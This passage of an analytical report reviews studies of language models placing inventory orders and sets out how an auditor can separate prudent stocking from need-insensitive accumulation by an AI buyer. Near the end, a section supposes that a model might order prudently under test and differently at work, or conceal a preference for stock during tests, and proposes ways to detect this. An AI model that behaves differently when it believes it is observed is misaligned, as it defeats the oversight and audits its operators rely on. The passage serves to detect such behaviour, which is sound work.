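The bell-shaped and uniform demand distributions have the same mean, but their standard deviations are about 50 and 87. Comparing them gives a rough test of how the models respond to variance, although the shape of demand also changes.

| Buyer | Unit cost 3, bell-shaped → uniform | Unit cost 9, bell-shaped → uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 184 → 225 | 117 → 75 |
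| GPT-4 | 181 → 182 | 176 → 175 |
| GPT-4o | 170 → 176 | 158 → 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 154 → 148 | 154 → 158 |

When a unit costs 9, the critical ratio is below one half, so a prudent buyer orders less as demand becomes more variable. GPT-4 hardly changed its orders at either cost. GPT-4o ordered more at both, which was right only at the low cost. A buyer that always adds stock when uncertainty rises would pass a test of the direction of its response in the warehouse, where the critical ratio is high. It would fail the same test at a low critical ratio, where it should order less.

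### Giving the model the formula

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues put the critical-ratio formula in the prompt and moved demand to between 901 and 1,200 units, a range in which every sensible order makes a profit. With uniform demand, the best order fell from 1,125 to 975 as the unit cost rose. GPT-4o's order fell by the same 150 units, from 1,126 to 976. GPT-4's order fell from 1,112 to 980, or 88 per cent of the optimal drop. LLaMA-8B's order fell from 1,002 to 1,001.

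The paper expresses these errors as percentages of the best order, which makes LLaMA-8B look better than it was. Its order at the high unit cost was 2.6 per cent too large, but the model had made less than 1 per cent of the required change in its order.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases come from the models' architecture and not from gaps in their knowledge, because some errors persisted even when the models had the formula. This is reasonable for LLaMA-8B, which miscalculated, and perhaps for GPT-4, which sometimes found the right answer and then adjusted it. In one reply, GPT-4 calculated 225 with the formula but ordered 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. The conclusion doesn't fit GPT-4o, whose response was almost perfect. The new demand range may have helped too, but GPT-4o also followed the formula closely in the original range.

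### Models that escaped the pull to the centre

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five models on a high-margin newsvendor problem for 20 rounds. They measured anchoring with a factor α, defined by

order = mean demand + (1 − α) × (best order − mean demand).

An α of 0 means the model placed the best order, and an α of 1 means it ordered mean demand. GPT-4o scored 1 when asked to maximise profit and 0.925 when asked to minimise losses. Qwen-2.5-72B scored about 0.7 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.405. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, so it ordered less than mean demand even though the margin was high. Only Gemini-2.5-flash-lite showed no anchoring on mean demand. The paper's introduction also lists GPT-4.1 among the models that overcame the bias, but its score means it made only about 60 per cent of the adjustment from mean demand to the best order.

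A prompt that encouraged slower, more reflective reasoning lowered Qwen's score to about 0.25. This suggests that prompt wording can affect a model's apparent prudence as much as the choice of model does.

The anchoring scores cover only one margin, so Gemini's result doesn't show that the model would respond to a change in cost. A buyer that always aimed for the same service level could score 0 at that margin and then order far too much if the margin fell.

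The two studies disagree about how much models chase demand, moving their orders towards the latest sales figure. Liu and colleagues found much more chasing than in people, while Zhao and colleagues found less. This may be partly because they measured chasing differently. Liu and colleagues counted how often an order moved towards the previous round's demand. An order that is unusually high by chance will probably exceed demand, and the next order will probably be lower, so random variation can look like chasing. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the correlation between each order and the previous demand.

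### Ordering alone, with a calculator or with advice

Baek and colleagues tested newer models on InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 ordering problems that each last about 50 periods. Of these, 720 use artificial demand and 600 use sales of H&M clothing. The critical ratio is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95.

The researchers compared four arrangements. In the first, a standard formula placed orders by itself, using the mean and standard deviation of past demand. In the second, a language model ordered by itself. In the third, the model supplied forecasts to the formula, which calculated the orders. In the fourth, the model received the formula's recommendation and decided whether to follow it.

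To see how far stocking followed the critical ratio, Baek and colleagues recorded the share of periods that ended with stock left over. The table gives this share as the critical ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.95:

| Arrangement | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 47% → 60% | 47% → 60% | 47% → 60% |
| Model forecasts, formula orders | 59% → 69% | 64% → 74% | 51% → 60% |
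| Formula recommends, model orders | 67% → 74% | 67% → 74% | 55% → 59% |
| Model alone | 74% → 76% | 75% → 83% | 54% → 58% |

Shelves start empty and many deliveries arrive late or never, so even the formula's share falls well short of 95 per cent, and the changes are more informative than the levels. Gemini's share rose by less than 3 percentage points when it ordered alone and by more than 10 when it only made forecasts, compared with almost 13 for the formula. Advice helped Gemini less than a calculator did and made almost no difference to GPT-5 Mini. Baek and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 Mini ignored the recommendation.

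The rewards provide a check that doesn't depend on counting stockouts. Baek and colleagues divide each buyer's profit by the profit from meeting all demand with no stock left over. The result equals

share of demand sold − (h/p) × (average leftover stock / average demand).

If a buyer ignored costs, its sales and leftover stock would be the same at every critical ratio. Its reward would then fall in a straight line as h/p rose. A buyer that adjusted its stock well would do better than that line at the highest h/p. These are the rewards for stable demand and immediate delivery, each averaged over eight problems:

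| Buyer | Ratio 0.95 (h/p = 1/19) | Ratio 0.8 (h/p = 1/4) | Ratio 0.5 (h/p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.971 | 0.905 | 0.778 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 0.966 | 0.883 | 0.619 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast alone | 0.957 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 0.923 | 0.866 | 0.751 |

A straight line through Gemini's rewards at the two higher ratios predicts a reward of 0.57 at the lowest ratio. Gemini earned 0.62, so it responded a little. The same calculation predicts 0.65 for the formula, which earned 0.78.

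Gemini's losses came almost entirely at the ratio of 0.5, where it held too much stock. GPT-5 Mini did worst relative to the formula at 0.95, where it held too little. A buyer that barely responds to costs can therefore seem to be hoarding stock or recklessly cutting it, depending on the costs it faces. When the models could use the formula as a calculator, all three came within about 0.01 of the formula's own reward at every ratio.

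When a model uses a calculator, the formula determines the response to holding cost, so that response doesn't show how the model weighs costs. The model can still add stock through its forecasts. If it entered lead-time demand into the warehouse's calculator as twice as variable as it was, safety stock would rise from 361 units to about 721, and every later change would still go in the prudent direction. Gemini's forecasts left stock over more often than the formula's own estimates did. Some of that stock was probably useful, because Gemini also detected rising demand and missing deliveries, which the formula could not.

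Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast date from late 2025, so these results may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026. gpt-5.6-sol wrote a near-optimal ordering program for Baek, and a model that can do that could in principle make its own calculator.

### A variance test waiting for its orders

One group of InventoryBench problems changes the variability of demand after period 15 while keeping its mean at 100. In one version, the standard deviation doubles from 25 to 50. With immediate delivery, a prudent target would rise from about 141 units to 182 at a critical ratio of 0.95, but would stay at 100 at a ratio of 0.5.

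This is close to the variance test the warehouse needs. But the published tables give only rewards, averaged over versions in which variability rises and versions in which it falls, so they don't show which way the orders moved. The formula earned 0.71, GPT-5 Mini alone 0.62, Gemini alone 0.58 and Grok alone 0.51. The benchmark is public, so an auditor could run the versions separately and record the orders.

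The auditor would also have to consider that a model's target could move because it had misread average demand rather than because it was hedging. In a problem with stable demand averaging 100, Gemini concluded from one period's sales of 145 that demand had risen, and forecast 145 to 150 for the next. Demand over the following five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. More variable demand would probably cause more mistakes like this.

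### Undercounted orders in transit

The models did much worse when deliveries took four periods. With stable demand and a critical ratio of 0.5, the formula earned 0.52, but GPT-5 Mini on its own earned 0.19 and the other two models earned about 0.02. At that ratio, holding a unit for one period costs as much as selling one earns. The benchmark also counts losses as zero, so a reward near zero means that the buyer carried over at least about as many units as it sold.

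*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in the beer game, a classroom simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order from the next stage up the chain and wait for their deliveries. Language models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, filled all four roles. The study ran each arrangement 32 times for 20 periods. Customer demand was drawn at random from a stable distribution given to the models.

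The researchers then used regression to estimate how each order depended on stock on hand, outstanding orders, recent orders from the customer, shipments received and time. A buyer with a stock target should order one unit less for each extra unit it has, whether on the shelf or on its way. In every arrangement, the models reduced their orders less for units on order than for units in stock. People make the same mistake. The reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also made it, as did models that could see stock levels at other stages.

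In the warehouse, this mistake would look like a fixed surplus. Suppose the buyer aimed for the prudent target of 1,261 units but counted only 80 per cent of the stock on order. About 900 units are on order at any time, so the buyer would overlook about 180 of them and keep its true total near 1,441. The extra 180 units would remain even if deliveries became perfectly regular or the holding cost doubled. Hanna Petersson's explanation for the Stockholm café's napkins describes an extreme case of this mistake, in which the system does not count forgotten orders.

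Moving 100 units from the shelves to the list of goods on order would show whether the surplus is deliberate or the result of an undercount. This buyer would order 20 more units, while a buyer with a fixed surplus would not change its order. This buyer's surplus would also shrink to about 100 units if the average lead time fell from nine days to five.

Zhao and colleagues found that language models held very different amounts of stock in a setting that resembles the warehouse, with variable lead times, deliveries in sequence and customers who wait. Qwen-2.5-72B held 6.8 periods' worth of demand on average and ran out in 26 per cent of periods. GPT-4.1 held 2.4 periods' worth and ran out in 25 per cent. Most of Qwen's extra stock evidently did not prevent shortages. Zhao and colleagues attribute its large orders to an overestimate of demand uncertainty, but they didn't test this by varying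 the uncertainty, and poor tracking of deliveries could also explain the orders.

Success in the newsvendor problem did not predict performance in the beer game. In *AIM-Bench*, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite was the only model without anchoring, but it had the worst bullwhip effect, which is the tendency of orders to swing more widely at each stage further from the customer. The newsvendor problem has no orders in transit, so a test based on it can't detect whether a model undercounts them.

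### When deliveries never arrive

Language models did better than the formula when some orders were lost. In the InventoryBench problems where a quarter of all orders never arrive, the formula earned 0.15 on average and Gemini alone earned 0.35. The formula buys too little because it keeps counting lost orders as stock in transit. In one case, it recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units in transit. Several of those shipments were long overdue, so Gemini counted only 390 units and ordered 210.

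That order was 210 units above the recommendation, and it was prudent. An auditor who uses a formula as the benchmark must therefore check that the formula has the facts available to the model. Gemini's average reward rose slightly, to 0.39, when it was given the recommendation and allowed to override it, whereas feeding its forecasts to the formula earned only 0.22. The best arrangement depends on the problem, because a calculator is better at weighing known costs but a model that makes the final decision is better at detecting a missing delivery.

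### Different orders from identical runs

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, ran the beer game repeatedly under identical conditions. For many older models, total costs varied between runs by 13 to 46 per cent of their average. Differences in early orders changed later stocks and backlogs, so small deviations grew over time and spread up the chain, even when customer demand was the same in every run. Sampling several answers to each prompt didn't solve the problem.

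Newer models did much better on average. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 per cent. The best arrangement had costs up to 80 per cent lower than those of student teams. It used the small model Qwen-3 4B with shared data, improved prompts and limits on orders. However, Long and colleagues report that systems with low average costs could still produce occasional very expensive runs.

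These percentages measure costs rather than stock targets, so they can't be used directly to plan a warehouse test. But if a model's target varied by even 10 per cent between runs, or about 126 units, an auditor would need roughly 46 runs at each holding cost for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the prudent response of 74 units.

Limits on orders can completely hide how a buyer would respond to a change in conditions. Long and colleagues gave each model a fixed budget, which stopped it from panic buying after a stockout. If the warehouse's budget capped stock on hand and on order at 1,400 units in total, a prudent buyer, an anchored buyer and a hoarder could all stay within the cap. But only the anchored buyer would have room to raise its target by 313 units when deliveries became more erratic.

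## How to interpret a flat or perverse response

If an AI buyer's stock target stays at 1,407 units when the holding cost doubles, the buyer may be accumulating stock regardless of need, but there are also more ordinary explanations. An auditor should check these in a fixed order, starting with those that would make the rest of the investigation pointless.

### Checks to make before suspecting accumulation

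The auditor should first find out what a prudent optimiser would do by running a solver in the same simulator, with the same sales history, costs and order limits. The solver may also leave its target unchanged, for instance because its critical ratio is low or because later deliveries can overtake earlier ones. If it does, the test can't count against the AI buyer. The auditor should then change the conditions until the solver does respond, for example by making orders arrive in sequence, and repeat the test under those conditions.

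If the solver responds and the AI buyer doesn't, the auditor should check that the changed parameter reached the buyer. For a language model, this means reading the exact text it received, since a new storage rate deep in a long contract may have fallen outside the context window. For a trained policy, it means checking the logged inputs. The auditor can then test whether a missing input explains the flat response by giving the buyer the new rate more directly, for example in its instructions. If a buyer with prudent safety stock then lowers its target by about 74 units, it was already sensitive to cost but hadn't received the new rate.

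A limit on orders can also keep a target from changing. Suppose the warehouse can have at most 1,400 units on hand and on order, and the standard deviation of lead time doubles to 4 days. A prudent buyer would want 1,574 units but has to stop at 1,400. If the auditor raises the limit to 2,000, the prudent buyer's target rises to 1,574 and stays there even if the limit goes higher, while a buyer that fills its capacity raises its target to 2,000. To find out whether a minimum order is hiding a response, the auditor removes the minimum and looks for smaller orders.

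A buyer that infers risk from its records takes time to respond to a change. If it uses its last 32 deliveries and only eight of them came after the change, the lead times in its records have a standard deviation of about 2.6 days rather than 4, so its safety stock should have risen by about 99 units rather than the full 313. Plotting the target over time shows whether it is still moving, and a longer run shows where it settles.

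The measurement may also be too weak to detect a change of the predicted size. To check this, the auditor can compare the confidence interval with the prudent response, and can also run a solver with a known response through the same procedure, from the raw logs to the final estimate. If the procedure can't recover the solver's fall of 74 units, it can't show that the AI buyer's target is flat. The auditor can fix this by using more histories or matching them better between conditions.

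A perverse response calls for the same checks, with particular care in choosing the benchmark. Scarcity or an expected price rise can give a prudent buyer good reason to stock up, but a solver given only demand, lead times, holding costs and shortage costs won't account for either.

### Orders that grow because goods are scarce

When goods run short, a supplier may divide them in proportion to customers' orders. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) proves that rational buyers who expect this will order at least as much as the newsvendor model recommends, and usually more. In the paper's model, several identical retailers place orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. Each retailer minimises its own holding and shortage costs, taking the others' orders as given.

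Suppose ten warehouses like the one in the example each place one order to cover demand over a lead time. There is a 10 per cent chance that the supplier will have only 9,000 units to share. Without that risk, each warehouse would order 1,261 units. With it, each orders about 1,350, because at that point the expected gain from ordering one more unit equals the expected loss:

- In a shortage, each warehouse receives 900 units, and ordering one more brings in about 0.6 of a unit. An extra unit delivered is worth 9 on average, because there is an even chance that it saves 19 and an even chance that it costs 1. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.6 × 9 = 0.54.
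- When supply is plentiful, the warehouse receives its whole order. Somebody needs the extra unit only 2 per cent of the time, so it loses 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 19 = 0.60 on average. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54.

Because all ten warehouses inflate their orders equally, none receives a larger share in a shortage. Orders also rise quickly with the chance of a shortage, reaching about 1,823 units when that chance is 20 per cent. Doubling the holding cost would then lower the order to about 1,305, a fall of about 518 units, compared with the 74 that the newsvendor model predicts. An auditor who left rationing out of the benchmark would see a large surplus and an exaggerated response to cost, and might conclude that the buyer valued stock for its own sake.

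*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a 1997 article by the same three researchers, gives a real example. Hewlett-Packard could not meet demand for its LaserJet III printer, so it rationed supply. Orders surged, and managers couldn't tell how much of the increase reflected real demand. When Hewlett-Packard ended the rationing, many resellers cancelled their orders.

Changing the rule for sharing scarce goods can separate this behaviour from accumulation. If the supplier allocates stock by past sales, as General Motors has long done, a larger order no longer earns a larger share. A buyer that was competing for its share should then stop inflating its orders, while one that accumulates regardless should continue. If the shortage is imaginary, accurate information about the supplier's stock and production should have the same effect. Lee and colleagues also recommend limiting free returns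 and cancellations, which let buyers exaggerate their orders without penalty.

Changing the allocation rule doesn't eliminate every prudent reason to stock up. In *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) studied 73 large stores of a Chinese supermarket chain, all supplied by one distribution centre. The centre filled orders first come, first served, so a store gained nothing by asking for more than it wanted. Yet the chance that a store ordered a product on a given day rose from 9.6 to 12.8 per cent when the centre's stock of it was in its lowest tenth. Of the 61 stores with enough data, 60 ordered more often at such times.

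The stores had good reason to hurry, because the centre filled only 36 per cent of orders when its stock was in the lowest tenth, compared with 95 per cent the rest of the time. Its stock also fell steadily enough for the stores to predict a shortage. Bray and colleagues compare the result to a bank run. The stores wanted all the stock they ordered, so they weren't exaggerating.

Their simplified model shows how abruptly a prudent target can change. Suppose each store expects to sell ten more units of a product before it goes out of fashion, a missed sale costs 19 and a leftover unit costs 1. While the centre has plenty of stock and delivers at once, each store needs only one unit. In a chain with enough stores, once the centre's stock falls to 30 units per store, every store raises its target to 31, which has about a 95 per cent chance of covering all its remaining sales. Customer demand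 and both costs are the same before and after the jump.

To rule out this kind of stockpiling, the auditor has to remove the scarcity. The supplier would guarantee to fill every order in full, then do so for long enough to make the guarantee believable. In the supermarket chain, half of the spells of rationing lasted at least 5 days and 1 per cent lasted at least 35, so a guarantee that had held for only a week would be weak evidence that supply was secure. If the warehouse's target was still far above 1,261 after several months of full deliveries, the risk of rationing would no longer be a good explanation.

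### Buying ahead of a price rise

A buyer that expects prices to rise should also stock up. Lee and colleagues analyse a supplier that switches at random between a low price and a high one. The best policy sets a higher stock target when the price is low. In their illustration, the target is 100 units at the low price and 30 at the high price, although demand follows the same pattern throughout.

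If a tester announces that the purchase price will rise by 5 tomorrow and stay there, each unit bought today saves 5 but costs 1 for every extra day in storage. Ignoring uncertainty, the warehouse should buy about five extra days' sales, or 500 units. At a holding cost of 2, it should buy only about 250. A tester who gave notice of increases in both the purchase price and the holding cost could see stock rise and mistake this for a perverse response to holding cost.

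*A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding* (Hansman, Hong and colleagues, 2023) developed a way to separate buying ahead of a price rise from precaution. It studied American households during the 2008 rice crisis, when the world price peaked at around $1,000 a tonne, about three times its 2007 average. Shelf prices hardly moved until after the peak. In the four most intense weeks, the average store sold over 11,000 ounces of rice a week, compared with just under 8,000 in other weeks. Shelf prices then settled about 35 per cent higher.

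Ordinary promotions show how much extra people buy when they know a price will soon go back up. Hansman and colleagues used this to work out, for each purchase during the crisis, the price rise the household would have had to expect if it were only buying ahead. They then checked how well these implied forecasts matched the later price rises for each product and store. If households had been buying only to beat the price rise, and had forecast it without bias, the slope of actual rises on implied forecasts would be 1. The more households were protecting themselves against uncertainty, the closer the slope would be to 0. The estimate was just over 0.1, so buying ahead played a part but precaution played a larger one. The researchers regard this as a lower bound for buying ahead, because measurement error reduces the slope.

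An auditor could calibrate an AI buyer in the same way. If the buyer adds 500 units when it knows that the price will rise by 5, an unexplained surplus of 300 units implies a forecast rise of 3. The auditor can then compare these implied forecasts with later price changes across many products. A slope near zero would show that expected prices don't explain the stock. The stock could still be either precautionary or indiscriminate, since neither kind would be related to later prices. A more direct test is to fix the purchase price by contract and tell the buyer. Any stock it bought to beat a price rise should then run down as the goods sell.

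### What each pattern leaves open

An auditor can rarely tell why a response is flat from that response alone, and so should look at the whole set of responses. The table is meant for use after the auditor has made the checks described above.

| Pattern | Explanations left | Next intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Flat to every change | A fixed figure; capacity filling; a value on stock above the holding cost; strong anchoring on average demand | Raise the storage limit, then raise the holding cost several times over |
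| Responds to variance but not to holding cost | A fixed service level; a holding cost missing from the objective | Change the required service level; retrain with a storage charge |
| All the right signs, but a surplus remains at zero variance | A forgotten minimum; a biased forecast; undercounted orders in transit | Move stock from the shelves to the list of goods on order; compare forecasts with demand |
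| Rises with risk but doesn't fall when the risk goes away | Slow learning; reasonable doubt that the calm will last; unsold stock; a target that only moves up | Extend the calm period; offer to buy back the surplus |
| Rises with holding cost | Smaller batches at a fixed fill rate; expected price rises; a cost with the wrong sign | Record the order-up-to level; fix the price; lower the holding cost |

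For a buyer that is flat to everything, raising the storage limit and raising the holding cost together distinguish most of the explanations. A higher storage limit changes the target of a buyer that fills its capacity, but not of one that uses a fixed figure. If the buyer does fill its capacity, a large enough rise in holding cost lowers its target if it values stock for its own sake, but not if it follows a simple rule. An anchored language model is usually easy to recognise because its target is close to the expected lead-time demand of 900 units.

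A buyer that responds to variance but ignores holding cost may be following an instruction to meet a fixed service level. If the auditor lowers the required level from 95 to 90 per cent and safety stock falls from 361 units to about 281, the buyer is applying that instruction correctly. The company may have chosen the wrong service level, but the buyer isn't accumulating stock regardless of need.

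A simple mistake in the objective can make stock rise with holding cost, the most alarming-looking of the five patterns. Suppose the money tied up in each unit costs 1.5 a day and storage costs 0.5, but someone entered storage with the wrong sign. The buyer acts as if holding a unit cost 1 a day, and keeps 361 units of safety stock. If the storage charge rises to 1, the buyer acts as if the total had fallen to 0.5, and raises its safety stock to 427. A prudent buyer would have cut its safety stock from 287 units to about 262. Lowering the storage charge should reduce the faulty buyer's stock, and inspecting the objective would confirm the cause.

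### Paying the buyer to give up stock

A buyer that has lowered its target can have nearly the same amount of a slow-selling product as one that hasn't until the surplus sells. An offer to buy back stock at its full purchase price removes this delay. A buyer that has lowered its target should return the surplus at once, while one that hasn't will keep it.

The auditor can also pay the buyer 1 a day for each unit of storage it gives up. This should affect a prudent buyer in the same way as raising the holding cost by 1, because keeping a unit now means forgoing that payment. Either change should lower the prudent target by 74 units. If the payment lowers the target but the storage charge didn't, the buyer was probably not taking the charge into account. If the target stays the same even when the payment is several times the holding cost, it becomes much more likely that the buyer is using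 a fixed figure or a capacity rule.

A trained policy may keep surplus stock only because its training never involved returning any. Maggiar and colleagues had to start their training runs with stock anywhere between zero and 20 times average demand, because otherwise surpluses worth returning would seldom have arisen. If a policy's training never included such surpluses, or the option to return them, its failure to respond to the offer is not evidence of how it values stock.

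### How much a flat response should change the auditor's mind

A flat response to holding cost is what a need-insensitive buyer would show, but many merely miscalibrated buyers would show it too. The following probabilities are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the auditor starts with three possibilities:

- The buyer is prudent (60 per cent).
- It is miscalibrated, meaning that it holds stock against risk but uses a wrong cost, a fixed service level or an objective without a holding cost (35 per cent).
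- It accumulates stock regardless of both risk and cost (5 per cent).

The auditor doubles the holding cost, and an equivalence test finds the response flat. The test would wrongly call a prudent buyer flat 5 per cent of the time. Half of miscalibrated buyers would be flat, along with 90 per cent of need-insensitive ones. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a flat result gives 0.030, 0.175 and 0.045, which add up to 0.25. Dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities:

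| Type of buyer | Before the test | Chance of a flat result | After a flat result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent | 60% | 5% | 12% |
| Miscalibrated | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Need-insensitive | 5% | 90% | 18% |

The flat response makes need-insensitive accumulation more than three times as likely as before, but miscalibration is still almost four times as likely as accumulation. If only 5 per cent of miscalibrated buyers responded flatly, the same result would raise the probability of accumulation to 49 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how often miscalibration also produces a flat response.

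Testing the response to risk would be more decisive, because most miscalibrated buyers still adjust to risk. Suppose the auditor now doubles the standard deviation of lead time. Among buyers that were flat to holding cost, 5 per cent of the prudent, 10 per cent of the miscalibrated and 90 per cent of the need-insensitive would be flat again. A second flat result would therefore raise the probability of accumulation from 18 per cent to 68 per cent, while a clear response would lower it to about 2 per cent.

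This calculation would be misleading if both flat results had the same innocent cause. A binding cap or a broken data feed could hide the response to risk as well as the response to cost. If 40 per cent of the miscalibrated buyers gave a second flat result for such reasons, that result would raise the probability of accumulation only to 36 per cent. The earlier checks on inputs and limits are useful partly because they rule out these shared causes. An auditor can estimate the probabilities, instead of guessing them, by building a set of buyers with known faults and running the same tests on each.

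### Correct responses at the wrong level

A buyer can also pass tests it should fail. If it always adds 146 units to the prudent target, it still responds to every change exactly as it should, so an auditor who examined only changes would approve it. But the warehouse's holding and shortage costs would be about 522 a day instead of 452, and across 10,000 similar products the buyer would hold 1.46 million units too many. An auditor can detect this surplus by checking the stock level in the cell with no variance.

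However, that cell can't reveal a buyer that overestimates risk by a constant percentage. If the buyer multiplies the standard deviation of lead-time demand by 1.4, its safety stock is about 505 units at the baseline but zero when there is no variance. Doubling the holding cost also reduces its safety stock by the same percentage as a prudent buyer's. Its responses have the right signs and proportions but are 40 per cent too large in units. When the standard deviation of lead time doubles, for example, the buyer adds about 438 units instead of 313. To catch this error, the auditor has to compare both safety stock levels and their changes with a benchmark that uses the true distributions.

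### Buyers that recognise a test

A language model might order prudently in a test and differently at work. Test prompts can have features that real ones lack, such as round numbers, invented product codes and a full description of the demand distribution. A prompt that gives a mean, a standard deviation and two unit costs resembles a textbook exercise, so a model might answer it with the textbook formula but fail to apply that formula to a day's emails and invoices. A model that concealed a preference for stock during tests could produce the same results.

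One check is to show the buyer a real day from the company's records in two separate sessions. The text should be identical except that one version includes a line describing the task as an exercise. The prudent target is the same in both, so a consistent difference over many such days would show that the buyer orders differently when it believes it is being tested. If there is no difference, the buyer may still have recognised both versions as tests.

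The auditor should therefore also compare the test results with operating records from periods when supplier reliability fell, storage rates changed or demand became more erratic without being staged for an audit. For each of these periods, the auditor works out the buyer's target from its orders and stock records, calculates how far a prudent target would have moved on the same information, and plots the buyer's changes against the prudent ones. A slope near 1 in the test and well below 1 in the records would be a warning.

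For instance, suppose the buyer raised its target by the full 313 units when the test doubled the standard deviation of lead time. Suppose the records also show that when a real supplier's standard deviation rose from 2 days to 3, the buyer added 40 units, about a quarter of the roughly 154 that a prudent buyer would have added. One episode could be a fluke, so the auditor would need to find the same gap between test and operation in many episodes.

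Natural episodes are harder to interpret than planned ones because several things can change at once. A supplier may become erratic just as its goods become scarce, which gives the buyer another reason to stock up. Comparisons between sites can also mislead. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (2023) found that in the LCBO retail chain, demand, size, location and other observable features explained less than half of the differences between store managers' ordering rules. Following one buyer over time avoids much of this problem.

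Operating records may also reflect human decisions. In the supermarket chain that Bray and colleagues studied, software recommended an order for every product each morning, and staff adjusted about 10 per cent of the recommendations. The software's formula didn't include the distribution centre's stock, but staff could see that figure on the ordering screen, so the rush to order when it ran low probably came from them. In a classroom experiment with 69 people, Baek and colleagues found that a language model earned 48.2 per cent of the ideal profit when it ordered alone and 53.4 per cent when a person saw its recommendation and made the final decision. The auditor should therefore compare the test results with the quantities the AI buyer recommended in operation. If the records contain only final orders, any difference from the test could come from the staff instead of the AI buyer.
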